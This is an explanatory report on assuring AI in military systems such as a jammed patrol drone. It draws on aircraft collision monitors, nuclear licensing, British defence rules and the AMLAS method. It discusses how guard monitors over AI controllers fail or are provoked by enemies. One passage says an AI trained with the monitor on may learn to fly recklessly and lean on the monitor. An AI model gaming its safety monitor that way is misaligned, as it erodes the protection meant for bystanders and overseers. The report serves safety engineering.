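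The second layer adds little if it relies on the primary AI's picture of the world, because it will miss any object the AI missed. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore consider giving it separate sensors or a simpler picture, in which every object is an obstacle with a safety margin around it. They also suggest feeding several different perception systems into one shared picture. The system would use that picture to predict what the sensors should detect next, and would look more closely when the error is large. They claim only weak assurance for this design, since some scenes are hard for every perception system.

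The layers work well for keeping an aircraft from hitting the ground, because the last safeguard can be simple. They help less with the drone landing in a field, where that safeguard would have to recognise a person, which is difficult without AI.

Planners can sometimes change the task so that a simple guard is sufficient. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of moving an autonomous shuttle bus from a public road to a closed track. A jammed aircraft could climb above the highest ground within its range, where the guard needs only an altitude reading, not a map or an exact position. Planners could also restrict a drone to landing in surveyed, fenced fields. But climbing exposes the aircraft to enemy radar, and the drone may have no such field within reach.

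Attacks on the wrong target are even harder for a monitor to prevent. A monitor can calculate when an aircraft is too close to the ground, but no instrument gives it a comparable measurement of whether a vehicle is a civilian bus. A monitor can enforce the time and area limits already described for a drone, cap the number of shots, and hold fire by default, a recovery manoeuvre that is easy to verify. These limits would prevent many wrong attacks, but not an attack on a civilian bus that is on an approved road at an approved time.

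A second classifier could check the first, but it would be another learned component that nobody can verify. Bloomfield and Rushby's classification puts such a design among those without strong assurance, because a verified rule is only as reliable as the perception it depends on. Even with a certified monitor, the system's users must still trust either the target recognition or a human who has already picked the target.

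### When the monitor takes over too often

Auto GCAS's good record comes from flights with human pilots, who rarely need it, but an AI might need it every day. If engineers train the AI with the monitor switched on and don't penalize takeovers, it may learn to dive at any angle and rely on the monitor to pull the aircraft out. More frequent takeovers would give the monitor more chances to fail.

Each takeover also interrupts the mission. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that simple guards cause abrupt and sometimes needless interventions, and that the primary system has to plan around them. A car, for example, may have to give up a safe manoeuvre because it would set off the emergency brakes. One of their remedies is to fit several guards, each designed for a narrow set of conditions, with a detector that selects the right one. A fighter might use a small height allowance over the sea and a larger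 one in mountains. The detector must be trustworthy too, but using a verified position to tell that the aircraft is over the sea is much easier than recognising a truck.

They also recommend monitoring lesser warning signs in service, which they call *safety performance indicators*. For an AI pilot, an obvious one is the number of takeovers per flight hour. An authority that looks only at crashes would rate two aircraft equally safe if neither crashed in a year, even if the collision-avoidance system had to take over once on one aircraft and 500 times on the other.

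An enemy may deliberately provoke takeovers by forcing a fight down to low altitude. A recovery that always rolls upright and pulls 5 g is predictable, which makes it easy to verify but also lets the enemy anticipate it. Varying the manoeuvre would make the aircraft harder to hit, but engineers would have to verify every variation.

After a recovery, Auto GCAS returns the aircraft to a pilot who may have regained consciousness by then. A jammed uncrewed aircraft can only be returned to the software that just flew it towards the ground, and which may do so again. Bloomfield and Rushby mention designs that add a separate fallback to the controller and its checker. On a jammed aircraft, the fallback could be a conventional autopilot that flies a stored route home after, say, three takeovers in ten minutes. An enemy who learned that limit could then send the aircraft home by forcing three takeovers.

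## Nuclear reactors designed to shut down without operators

A collision-avoidance system needs working sensors and a computer to keep an aircraft from hitting the ground. Some nuclear reactors can shut down without either because they rely on gravity and heat. Reactor licensing is also probably the most developed civilian licensing system. Civil aviation has at least as much experience with faults, but nuclear licensing also requires owners to plan for armed attackers, which makes it more similar to the military case.

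### What a nuclear licence fixes in advance

A nuclear regulator is supposed to be independent of anyone who wants the reactor built. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress moved regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Guerra and Khlaaf, in a critical study of nuclear licensing for the AI Now Institute, a research group, describe the NRC as shielded from political and industry influence from then until 2025.

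The regulator also sets the design basis in advance. It includes specific accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, that must not harm people outside the plant.

An American power reactor's licence covers its design for up to 40 years, after which the owner has to apply for renewal. Until then, the owner can make minor changes without the regulator's approval, but needs a licence amendment for any change that significantly affects the safety argument. This rule would be hard to apply to a retrained neural network, because engineers can't trace what retraining has changed as easily as they can compare a new pump with the old one.

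A fixed list of accidents can also leave some out. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, several small equipment failures combined, operators who lacked clear information switched off an essential safety system, and part of the core melted. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that a 1975 government study had ranked this type of accident among the most probable. The study used *probabilistic risk assessment*, which traces chains of failures and estimates how likely each one is. Its estimates were uncertain and it overlooked causes such as earthquakes, but it had identified the right kind of chain. Tracing the chains of failures that could follow when a drone's communications are jammed could be worthwhile too, even if nobody trusts the probabilities.

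### Five levels of defence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides defence in depth into five levels. Each should still work if the levels before it have failed. The right-hand column applies each level to the patrol drone.

| Purpose of the level | Example in a reactor | Equivalent for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent faults | Engineers use thick pipes and inspect the welds | The radio resists jamming |
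| 2. Detect and control faults | The control system cuts power when the coolant gets too warm | The drone circles and tries to regain the link |
| 3. Control accidents within the design basis | Emergency pumps inject water after a pipe breaks | The drone follows its stored route home |
| 4. Limit severe accidents | A containment building holds in gas from a melted core | The missile disarms and the drone ditches in an empty area |
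| 5. Reduce the harm from a release | Officials evacuate the neighbours and hand out iodine tablets | Troops warn residents and collect the wreck |

The fifth level depends on people knowing that something has gone wrong and where. A nuclear plant's location is known, and the authorities rehearse the evacuation. A jammed drone may come down without anyone on its own side knowing, so its designers should probably rely on only the first four levels.

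### Shutting down without power or people

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. Control rods stop the reaction by absorbing neutrons. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so if the electricity fails for any reason, the rods fall in and shut the reactor down.

Heat can slow the reaction too. As uranium fuel gets hotter, more of its atoms absorb neutrons without splitting, and in some designs the core expands enough for more neutrons to escape. American engineers tested this in April 1986 at EBR-II, an experimental reactor in Idaho. With the reactor at full power and its automatic shutdown disabled, they switched off the main cooling pumps. The core warmed, the reaction died away, and the fuel survived. In a second test that day, they cut off the route through which the reactor normally shed its heat,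 with the same result. Few safety cases for any machine include such a direct test, though this one covered a single reactor of an unusual type. The reaction can pick up again as the fuel cools, so a reactor that relies on this effect still needs rods to keep it shut down.

Stopping the reaction is only half of the job, because radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat. A common approximation for this *decay heat*, as a fraction of full power, is

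0.066 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

where T is how long the reactor ran and t is the time since shutdown, both in seconds. After a year of running, the fraction is about 1.1 per cent an hour after shutdown and 0.5 per cent after a day. For a large plant that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that means 32 megawatts and then 14. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded nearly all the emergency generators, cooling failed, and three cores melted. The reactors had entered a safe state but could not remain in it.

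Small reactors are easier to cool after shutdown. An hour later, a reactor that ran at 3 megawatts of heat produces only about 32 kilowatts, comparable to a boiler in a large house. It also has more surface for each kilogram of fuel than a large reactor, so the heat may escape through the walls to the surrounding air without a pump. Some designs use TRISO fuel, tiny uranium particles with coatings that hold in radioactive products at very high temperatures. But these features depend on the reactor keeping its shape. An explosion can bend a rod channel, so that gravity no longer pulls the rod in, or bury an air duct, so that convection no longer removes the heat.

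The same approach suits a weapon's firing circuit, where a spring can open a switch whenever the current stops. It doesn't suit an aircraft in flight, because gravity, which moves a control rod to its safe position, can make a drone crash into people below.

### What a shared fault does to the numbers

Suppose a plant has three protective layers, each of which fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, all three fail together in

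0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

of cases, or one in a million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each layer's failures come from a cause that disables all three. The shared cause alone gives

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

which is 5 in 10,000, about 500 times worse. The remaining independent failures add less than one in a million. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make almost no difference, whereas reducing the shared portion from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would make the plant five times safer.

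A single accident can defeat several safety mechanisms. In 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*). One of the bombs had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more, so only a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion.

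Reactor software can have the same weakness as a rocket's two safety channels, since identical copies contain the same faults. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites operating experience in which such faults were the main common-cause concern for digital reactor controls. The established remedy is to build each layer differently from the others. Three identical copies of a neural network would all misread the same image, so the shared portion of that kind of error is 100 per cent and the second and third copies give no protection against it.

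An attacker who can trigger the shared fault removes the protection of chance altogether. Let a be the probability that the enemy has found the fault and can set it off. The layers then fail with a probability of about

a + (1 − a) × 0.0005

If a, the chance of a capable enemy, is only 1 per cent, the chance of failure is roughly 1 in 95. Engineers often grade safety functions by *safety integrity level*, or SIL. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) reproduces a table in which a function at SIL 4, the highest grade, fails at most once in 10,000 demands, while one at SIL 1 may fail up to once in ten. Three independent layers would do better than SIL 4 requires. The shared fault lowers them to the SIL 3 range, and a 1 per cent chance of a capable enemy lowers them to SIL 1, with no change to the hardware.

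### The attackers a plant must withstand

Nuclear regulators set out the attackers a plant must be able to withstand in a written statement called the *design-basis threat*. The public part of the American version lists a well-trained armed group, help from an insider, vehicle bombs, and attacks by boat and on computers. The numbers of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret. The NRC tests plant guards in mock assaults, known as force-on-force exercises.

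NRC rules have long excused plant owners from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, because defending the country is the government's job. The civil model therefore leaves out the opponents that military systems are built to face. A military authority could borrow the statement's format but would have to write new contents.

For the patrol drone, a useful statement might specify:

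- how many jammers the enemy has, their range and frequencies, and how long they can transmit before someone attacks them;
- whether the enemy can forge satellite signals, and how precisely;
- what decoys and camouflage the enemy could prepare with a week's notice;
- whether the enemy holds a captured drone or a copy of its recognition software;
- what a bribed technician or supplier could alter;
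- when the statement expires, and which events, such as the loss of a drone, end it early.

It should also list the attacks that the design does *not* have to withstand, so that commanders know when they are relying on luck.

Such a statement would be mostly secret, and almost everyone allowed to read it would have a reason to make it milder, because assuming a weaker enemy makes a weapon cheaper to build and quicker to approve. The civil system has had this problem. In 2006 GAO, the congressional auditor, reported on how the NRC had revised its description of the threat after the attacks of September 2001. NRC staff had removed some weapons from a draft after hearing from the industry. GAO thought this made the threat appear to depend on what plants could afford to resist.

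The NRC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, don't fill this gap. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a November 2026 notice places threat assessment and force-on-force tests outside the committee's reviews. The change takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

GAO could expose the problem because it had access to secret drafts and didn't answer to the NRC. A military threat statement would need a reviewer with the same access and independence. Intelligence staff outside the weapon programme could write the statement, and auditors with security clearance could compare each draft with the last and ask who had requested the changes. The authority could publish the broad categories of attack, as the NRC does, without revealing numbers. It could also hire a test team to study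 the design documents and try attacks that the statement omits. After any combat use, investigators should compare what the enemy did with the assumptions in the statement. Secrecy would still prevent outsiders from judging how well the auditors had done their work.

### Reactors that may run themselves

The NRC has so far tried to fit AI into its existing rules. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Matt Dennis, a data scientist at the agency, cited a review that found those rules flexible enough for many uses, though the agency was considering more specific requirements. The review dates from 2024, when plants were using AI only for work unrelated to safety. The Southwest Research Institute wrote it, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so it is advice rather than a ruling. NRC slides list eight possible gaps identified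 in the review, including rules that imply manual action, start-up tests that may omit AI, and software for critical applications.

Grosvenor and colleagues read the review as expecting physics-based models rather than learned ones in roles that matter for safety. They have an interest in that reading because they work for MSBAI, whose product divides the work this way. Their reading is still consistent with the guarded designs that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend for AI in general.

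In May 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed Part 57, a separate set of rules for very small reactors. The proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), lists military bases among the likely users. The NRC expects to issue an operating licence within 6 to 12 months of accepting a good application. President Trump had ordered a final rule by 23 November 2026.

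To qualify, a reactor must be physically unable to do much harm. National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* sets out the main tests. An accident must not expose someone at the site boundary to more than 1 rem of radiation, and the reactor must not contain more than ten tonnes of uranium, thorium and plutonium. Under the model most radiation authorities use, 1 rem adds roughly a 1 in 2,000 lifetime chance of fatal cancer. The applicant can calculate the dose from either a deliberately extreme accident or the worst physically realistic one.

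If the dose stays below 1 rem whatever the controller does, the authority can protect people nearby without proof that the controller is reliable. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of its proposal, *Proposed Part 57*, says applicants could include features for remote or autonomous operation. These features need not use AI, since conventional automatic controls can also run a simple reactor. According to Power Magazine, one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors.

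Operating a reactor remotely brings back the problem of the lost link. If someone cuts the cable to a reactor on a military base, the reactor can either shut down or keep running unsupervised. Shutting down is safe, but it lets an enemy black out the base just by cutting the cable. Running unsupervised suits the base's commander because it keeps the radar working, but it depends more on the controls. Passive features make both options safer for people nearby.

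Part 57 would also loosen some of the requirements that make nuclear licensing a model. Owners could make more changes without a license amendment, and inspectors would visit for particular checks instead of working at the site full time. In some cases, applicants could define terms such as "safety-related" themselves. These changes are easier to defend for a reactor that meets the dose limit under any fault, but they all depend on the original dose calculation being correct.

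### The Army as customer and regulator

The US Army is buying microreactors through a programme called Janus. In August 2026 it awarded up to $2.2 billion to five companies to build and operate them at military installations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. In October, Fort Benning in Georgia assessed a site for three one-megawatt reactors from Radiant, one of the five companies.

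The Army will probably authorise these reactors itself. A presidential order of May 2025 told it to have a reactor "regulated by the United States Army" running at a domestic base by 30 September 2028, and American law has long allowed military reactors to operate without an NRC licence. The Army would be both the customer and the regulator, a combination that Congress ended for civil power in 1974. The Army's own SL-1 in Idaho, a small prototype for remote bases, killed its three operators in January 1961. One of them lifted a control rod too far by hand, and power surged too fast for anything to stop it.

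Military approval may also carry over into civil licensing. In autumn 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies reuse data from reactors built for the Department of Energy or the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports objections that classified data could hide problems from civilian reviewers and that military programmes may accept different risks. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet all its requirements and that it will review each design independently. Those reviews depend on having enough staff to do them, and NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks".

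Reusing data makes sense where the physics is the same, since a test of how fuel behaves at high temperature is as valid in Idaho as in Ohio. A military decision that a risk was acceptable doesn't carry over to civil reactors in the same way, because soldiers on a base have accepted dangers that people living near a civil plant have not.

### A robot in a storage pond

*Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) shows how a nuclear safety case might treat AI directly. Its example is a hypothetical robot boat that steers partly by machine learning as it surveys a pond where a nuclear site stores used fuel under more than ten metres of water. The hazard is that the boat hits the pond wall or the pond's contents. Anderson and Dennis estimate that a collision would expose someone to less than 2 millisieverts, a fifth of the Part 57 limit.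 The British nuclear regulator and the operator of the Sellafield site commented on the safety case, but nobody has approved it.

Anderson and Dennis offer two ways to control the hazard. Method 1 surrounds the robot with whiskers. When a whisker touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts power to the propellers. This is crude, since a more capable robot could steer around the obstacle, but engineers can calculate how often a switch and a relay will fail. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that a site could use Method 1 now. They still want the robot to avoid most collisions by itself, because frequent stops would wear out the parts and tempt operators to disable the whisker system.

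Method 2 lets the robot take evasive action. An image classifier and a separate sensor, such as sonar or a laser scanner, both look for obstacles. If either detects one, a controller made of explicit rules chooses how to avoid it. Engineers can check those rules with software that explores every state the rules can reach. If the controller takes too long, a timer can cut the power, as in Method 1. The safety argument doesn't rely on the machine learning. Anderson and Dennis say the method isn't ready, mainly because the checking tools are still academic software and the programming languages don't suit safety-critical work.

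The voting arrangement in Method 2 would suit a weapon. In that method, the classifier can make the robot more cautious, but it cannot overrule the other sensor and declare the water clear. A drone's recognition software could likewise be allowed to stop an attack but not to authorise one that a human hadn't approved. This protects bystanders only from attacks the software might wrongly authorise. The software may still mistake a bus for the approved truck and fail to stop the attack.

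### The dispute over acceptable risk

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that military AI isn't being held to the standards that safety engineers would apply to any other critical system. As an example of a better approach, they cite the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found risk analysis during the nuclear arms race. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose no one to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and thought elected governments should decide such limits after experts had measured the risks. Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI companies are now setting limits for their own products and citing the race with China to justify lax ones. They also accuse the companies of using terms such as "safety case" for general tests that aren't tied to a specific use or a numerical target.

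Khlaaf and Myers West's main military example is Israel's use of AI to help select targets in Gaza. According to press reports, language models transcribed and translated intercepted calls, and the results fed into further systems. Errors accumulate along such a chain. If four steps are each right 95 per cent of the time and err independently, all four are right only 81 per cent of the time. They conclude that systems in use perform far below the levels other industries would accept.

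They support this with reports of poor accuracy, not a measured failure rate for a fielded weapon. A safety integrity level also measures how often a protective device fails when needed, so it can't be applied directly to software that recommends targets. The comparison works best where the AI is the last safeguard, as it might be on a jammed drone that has to recognise people in its landing field.

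They also reject average human performance as a benchmark because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A commander may find this too strict, since the alternative to an imperfect system is often a tired analyst or an unguided shell. But an average hides shared failures. Unlike a thousand analysts, a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, especially if an enemy has found it.

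Guerra and Khlaaf say that the nuclear industry's standards are slipping, partly to supply electricity for AI. They object to a White House order of February 2025 that gave the president's budget office oversight of the NRC's rule-making, and to another in May that set an 18-month limit for deciding on any new reactor. The May order also called for reconsidering the principle that owners should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that the NRC dropped the "as low as reasonably achievable" wording from its new general licensing rule in March 2026, though the rule gives probabilistic risk assessment a bigger role than before. Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise companies that use language models to draft licensing documents. They think engineers come to understand the plant by writing the argument themselves,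 so having a model write it defeats the purpose.

Supporters of faster approval also have a reasonable case. The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 57* argues that rules written for giant plants may add cost and delay to a small, simple reactor without making it much safer. University research reactors have operated under lighter rules for decades. Regulators had approved two nuclear plants under the previous framework since 1989, according to figures from the American Action Forum, a policy group, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). Delay is also dangerous for the military, because a base without a reactor may depend on fuel convoys that an enemy can ambush. However, even the Breakthrough Institute warns that Part 57's success will depend partly on its assumptions about remote and autonomous operation.

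The two sides disagree more about deadlines than about graded approval. Part 57 shortens the review because the reactor can do less harm, which a regulator can check. The 18-month limit applies to every type of reactor, including large and unfamiliar ones, so it may cut short a review that needs more time. Military authorities could likewise approve a 250-gram scout drone quickly because even a complete software failure would do little damage. The damage from the patrol drone's missile is not similarly limited, so approving it quickly would require much better evidence about whatever decides to fire it.

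## The British safety case for AI in military aircraft and ships

In the British armed forces, a named officer, called the *duty holder*, must take personal responsibility for the danger that equipment poses to life. Military aircraft have duty holders at three levels: the commander of the unit that flies them, a more senior officer, and the head of the service. A commander who cannot reduce a risk far enough must refer it to a more senior duty holder or stop flying.

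The duty holder relies on a safety case, which must show that each risk to life is both tolerable and *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). No saving can justify a risk above the tolerable limit. Below that limit, the duty holder must keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next improvement would be grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

Suppose a fleet of 50 patrol drones has a 1 in 500 chance of killing a bystander in an emergency landing at some point in its service life. A second landing sensor would halve that chance and cost £1,000 per drone, or £50,000 for the fleet. This would prevent an expected 0.001 deaths, at £50 million per death prevented. British government appraisals value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the duty holder could reasonably decline to fit the sensor. If enemy jamming raises the chance to 1 in 5, the same sensor costs £500,000 per death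 prevented, and leaving it off would be hard to defend. The ALARP test can therefore require the second sensor on drones used at the front but not on the same drones used on a training range.

The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates military aircraft, is part of the Ministry of Defence but separate from the people who buy and fly the aircraft. The government set it up in 2010 after the loss of a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case, finished in 2005, had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway.

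### When the machine takes over the operator's judgement

*Operating itself safely* (Spayne, Lacey and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Royal Navy splits a safety case into a "safe to operate" certificate, which covers the equipment, and an "operate safely" declaration, which covers the trained people who use it. In the paper's example of a handgun, the gun has certificates for its design, calibration and maintenance, and the soldier has a qualification showing that he can judge when to pull the trigger.

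Spayne and colleagues picture the two statements as circles that move closer together as a machine becomes more autonomous, and overlap once AI inside the weapon decides when to fire. They propose a method for certifying that such a weapon is "safe to operate itself safely".

The drone's certificate and the "operate safely" declaration start to overlap well before a machine selects human targets, and whether Britain should allow that is a separate dispute. When jamming cuts the patrol drone's link, its landing software has to decide whether children are playing in a field, even if the software cannot fire weapons. The operator was trained to make that decision, and the "operate safely" declaration covered the operator. The drone's own certificate now has to cover the judgement as well as the machinery.

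An examiner can pass a human operator after a few dozen supervised flights because people who handle those flights well can usually cope with an unfamiliar landing field. Nobody can safely assume the same of an image classifier. A commander can also ground one operator who shows poor judgement, but a flaw in the landing software would affect every drone in the fleet because they all carry the same software.

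### What JSP 936 requires

The Ministry of Defence sets out its main rules for AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The rules apply to projects ranging from personnel software to weapons. Each major branch of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. Projects with greater ethical risk need more senior approval. The most critical go to one of the ministry's top civil servants or, exceptionally, to ministers.

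Several of the rules matter for a jammed drone:

- The project team must define the conditions in which the AI will work and limit its behaviour, for example by area, time or function.
- The team must demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it meets conditions outside those limits.
- Someone or something must monitor the surroundings during use to check that the AI is still within its approved conditions.
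- The security analysis must cover poisoned training data and inputs that an enemy has designed to mislead the AI.
- If an enemy could push the system outside its approved conditions, the team must consider carefully how it should fail, including whether it should fail safe or keep operating.

Without a communications link, nobody at base can check whether the light, weather and terrain are still within the conditions the drone was approved for, so the drone must check this itself. That check becomes a safety function and needs its own evidence.

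A team that adapts a civil robot must also identify the *military delta*, the difference between the conditions the robot was designed for and those of military use. For example, a parcel drone that lands in the nearest open space when it loses its link might be acceptable in a suburb, but doing so on a battlefield could let the enemy capture it. The team must test how much the robot's performance drops in military conditions, and the Ministry of Defence highlights hostile action in particular.

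When AI replaces a human, the team may argue that the risk is no greater than before, a standard the ministry calls "globally at least equivalent". For a jammed drone, the team has to choose what to compare the landing software with. One option is an operator with a working link, who might be much better than the software at spotting people in a field. The other is a blind landing, since an operator without a link can do nothing. Even a poor classifier would improve on a blind landing, so the second comparison is far easier to satisfy, but it is fair only if the drone would have flown that mission without the classifier.

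In the cover note to JSP 936, the ministry calls the document an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Projects that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the extra risk. But if the uncertainty about the AI's safety is too great for the application, the project must not use AI.

### What the aviation regulator says without a standard

Engineers who put AI in a British military aircraft have no dedicated standard to follow. The regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, first addressed this in *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (February 2024). It promised a comprehensive suite of standards and told applicants to keep using existing principles until then. Applicants who could not show compliance, because no suitable AI standard existed or because the AI was unpredictable, were to make their argument in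 the aircraft's safety case and support it with rigorous trials. Any AI likely to affect airworthiness, such as in the engines or flight controls, also needed fail-safe modes.

The regulator still had no standard of its own to offer 20 months later, when it issued the Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025). This notice is guidance, but it gives applicants a clearer route. For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item, a document that sets out how the applicant will deal with an issue the normal rules don't settle. The regulator then has to agree to it. Applicants can draw on four sources of civil guidance:

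- the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's AI roadmap and its guidance on machine learning;
- AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety arguments about machine learning;
- a standard for developing and approving AI in aviation, which the industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE were still drafting;
- objectives for autonomous systems from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group.

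Smaller uncrewed aircraft often need no certificate. How closely the regulator scrutinises them depends on the danger they pose to people, their technical characteristics and their intended use. It advises developers to contact it early to agree on an approach.

For early uses of machine learning, the Military Aviation Authority recommends training a model and then freezing it. It also recommends reducing how much depends on the AI, for example by adding a conventional monitor like the one on the F-16. For systems that continue to adapt in service, it suggests safety nets, manual overrides and "kill switches". Of these, only an onboard safety net still works when a drone's communications are jammed.

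In its 2024 notice, the regulator relied heavily on trials to make up for missing standards. In its 2025 notice, it added that nobody can test AI in all foreseeable conditions, and that testing is no substitute for developing the software properly. It also wants operators to keep looking for evidence against the safety claim once the aircraft is in service. This correction is sensible because demonstrating a low failure rate takes so many trials. But neither notice covers jamming or an enemy who tries to mislead the AI, so applicants have to address those threats in the safety argument on their own initiative.

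### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) has six stages, each with a template for part of the safety argument. A team could apply it, for example, to the camera software that checks whether the patrol drone's landing field is clear.

1. **Scoping.** The team describes the drone and its surroundings and works out which safety requirement falls on the learned component. Here, the software must report any person in the field before the drone descends below 30 metres. The evidence is a hazard analysis that traces this requirement back to the danger of hitting someone.
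2. **Requirements.** The team turns this into measurable targets. The software might have to detect 99 per cent of people in daylight, including in rain and when tall grass partly hides them. This stage yields the targets and a record of experts checking that they are strict enough.
3. **Data.** The team specifies which pictures it needs and collects them in three separate sets: one for training, one for the developers' own tests, and one that the developers don't see. The evidence includes a log of where the pictures came from and checks that they are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The ministry lists the same four properties in JSP 936.
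4. **Learning.** The developers train the model. They keep a log explaining why they chose this type of model and these settings, and they record their internal test results.
5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on the unseen pictures. Their results show whether it meets each target from the second stage, and their log shows that the tests were independent.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model on the drone and tests it with the real camera and computer. This yields integration test results and a record of the model's errors, along with a plan for handling them, such as what the drone does when mud covers the lens.

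Teams often have to return to an earlier stage. For example, if the model misses people in orange jackets during verification, the fault may lie in the data stage, because hardly anyone in the training pictures wore orange.

AMLAS lets a reviewer trace the steps from the hazard to the pictures, which makes a missing requirement easier to spot. This record shows that the team worked carefully, but not how the network reaches its answer. Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, say that AMLAS is still evolving and does not yet suit the most safety-critical uses. They add that it focuses more on failures specific to machine learning than on broader faults over a system's life.

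An AMLAS safety argument covers enemy behaviour only if the team includes it in the requirements. For example, a target of 99 per cent "in daylight" does not specify how the software must perform on soldiers under camouflage netting. If the team does not add those soldiers to the requirements at the second stage, it will probably not collect pictures of them at the third, and the software can pass verification without being tested on them.

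### A safety case for one landing

AMLAS covers one component, so the safety case has to connect that component to the rest of the drone. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems in work for the ministry's research laboratory. In these templates, each case consists of *claims* (assertions about the system), *evidence*, and *arguments* for why the evidence supports the claims. An argument needs justification too. If a claim rests on five smaller ones, someone must explain why those five are enough.

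The main claim for the patrol drone could be that if it loses its link anywhere in its operating envelope, it lands in an approved area without harming anyone. The table breaks this claim into five sub-claims. Its last column gives one *defeater* for each, which is a doubt that would overturn the sub-claim if nobody could answer it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumed limit on the enemy | Defeater |
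|---|---|---|---|
| The drone starts its return within 30 seconds of losing the link | Software analysis of every order in which messages can arrive; flights against a jammer | Cannot forge the operator's messages | A weak link keeps resetting the timer |
| It finds the landing area to within 20 metres | Flights without satellite signals, using a camera to correct drift | Can jam satellite navigation but cannot deceive the camera | Snow hides the landmarks |
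| It has enough charge to get there | Battery tests in the cold; wind records | Cannot damage the drone | The link drops late in the patrol, in a headwind |
| The area is clear of people, or the drone goes elsewhere | AMLAS evidence; inspections of the fence | Cannot study a copy of the classifier | Someone is sheltering under a tarpaulin |
| The missile stays disarmed until a recovery team arrives | Inspection of the firing circuit; drop tests | Cannot reach the drone first | A hard landing damages the safety switch |

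These five sub-claims aren't quite enough to establish the main one, because the drone might collide with a helicopter on the way to the field, or its motor might fail over a village. The argument needs at least one more sub-claim, about the flight itself.

The fourth sub-claim shows how much the choice of landing field can contribute. Suppose someone is in the fenced field on one landing in 50, the classifier misses a person once in 100 times, and the drone injures anyone within two metres of where it touches down. In a field 50 metres square, a circle of that size covers about 1/200 of the ground. If the person could be standing anywhere in the field, the chance of an injury is

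1/50 × 1/100 × 1/200 = 1/1,000,000

Without any classifier, the chance would still be 1 in 10,000, so the fence and the size of the field reduce the risk more than the AI does. A tester can support the classifier's figure of 1 in 100 with about 300 trials and no misses, instead of the three million needed to demonstrate one in a million directly. This is an example of the regulator's advice to rely less on the AI.

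An enemy can remove these protections one at a time. If the enemy jams only when someone is in the field, the chance of an injury rises to 1 in 20,000. If the enemy can also hide that person from the classifier, it rises to 1 in 200, and the size of the field is the only protection left. False position signals could remove that too by sending the drone to a market square, where it would hit someone almost wherever it landed. The second sub-claim, about navigation, therefore deserves the most scrutiny in wartime, even though the classifier is the part that contains a neural network.

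### Doubts that would overturn the case

Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds of defeater. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, such as a trial in which the drone landed on a road. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the claim that doesn't show it is false, such as the discovery that the jammer in the trials was much weaker than the enemy's.

The team can answer a defeater with new evidence or a change to the design. If that fails, it can narrow the claim or ask the duty holder to accept the remaining risk. In the snow example in the table, the team could test the drone over snow-covered ground, add a sensor that doesn't rely on landmarks, or limit the drone to months without snow. Each answer can raise new doubts. For example, the enemy might be able to jam the added sensor.

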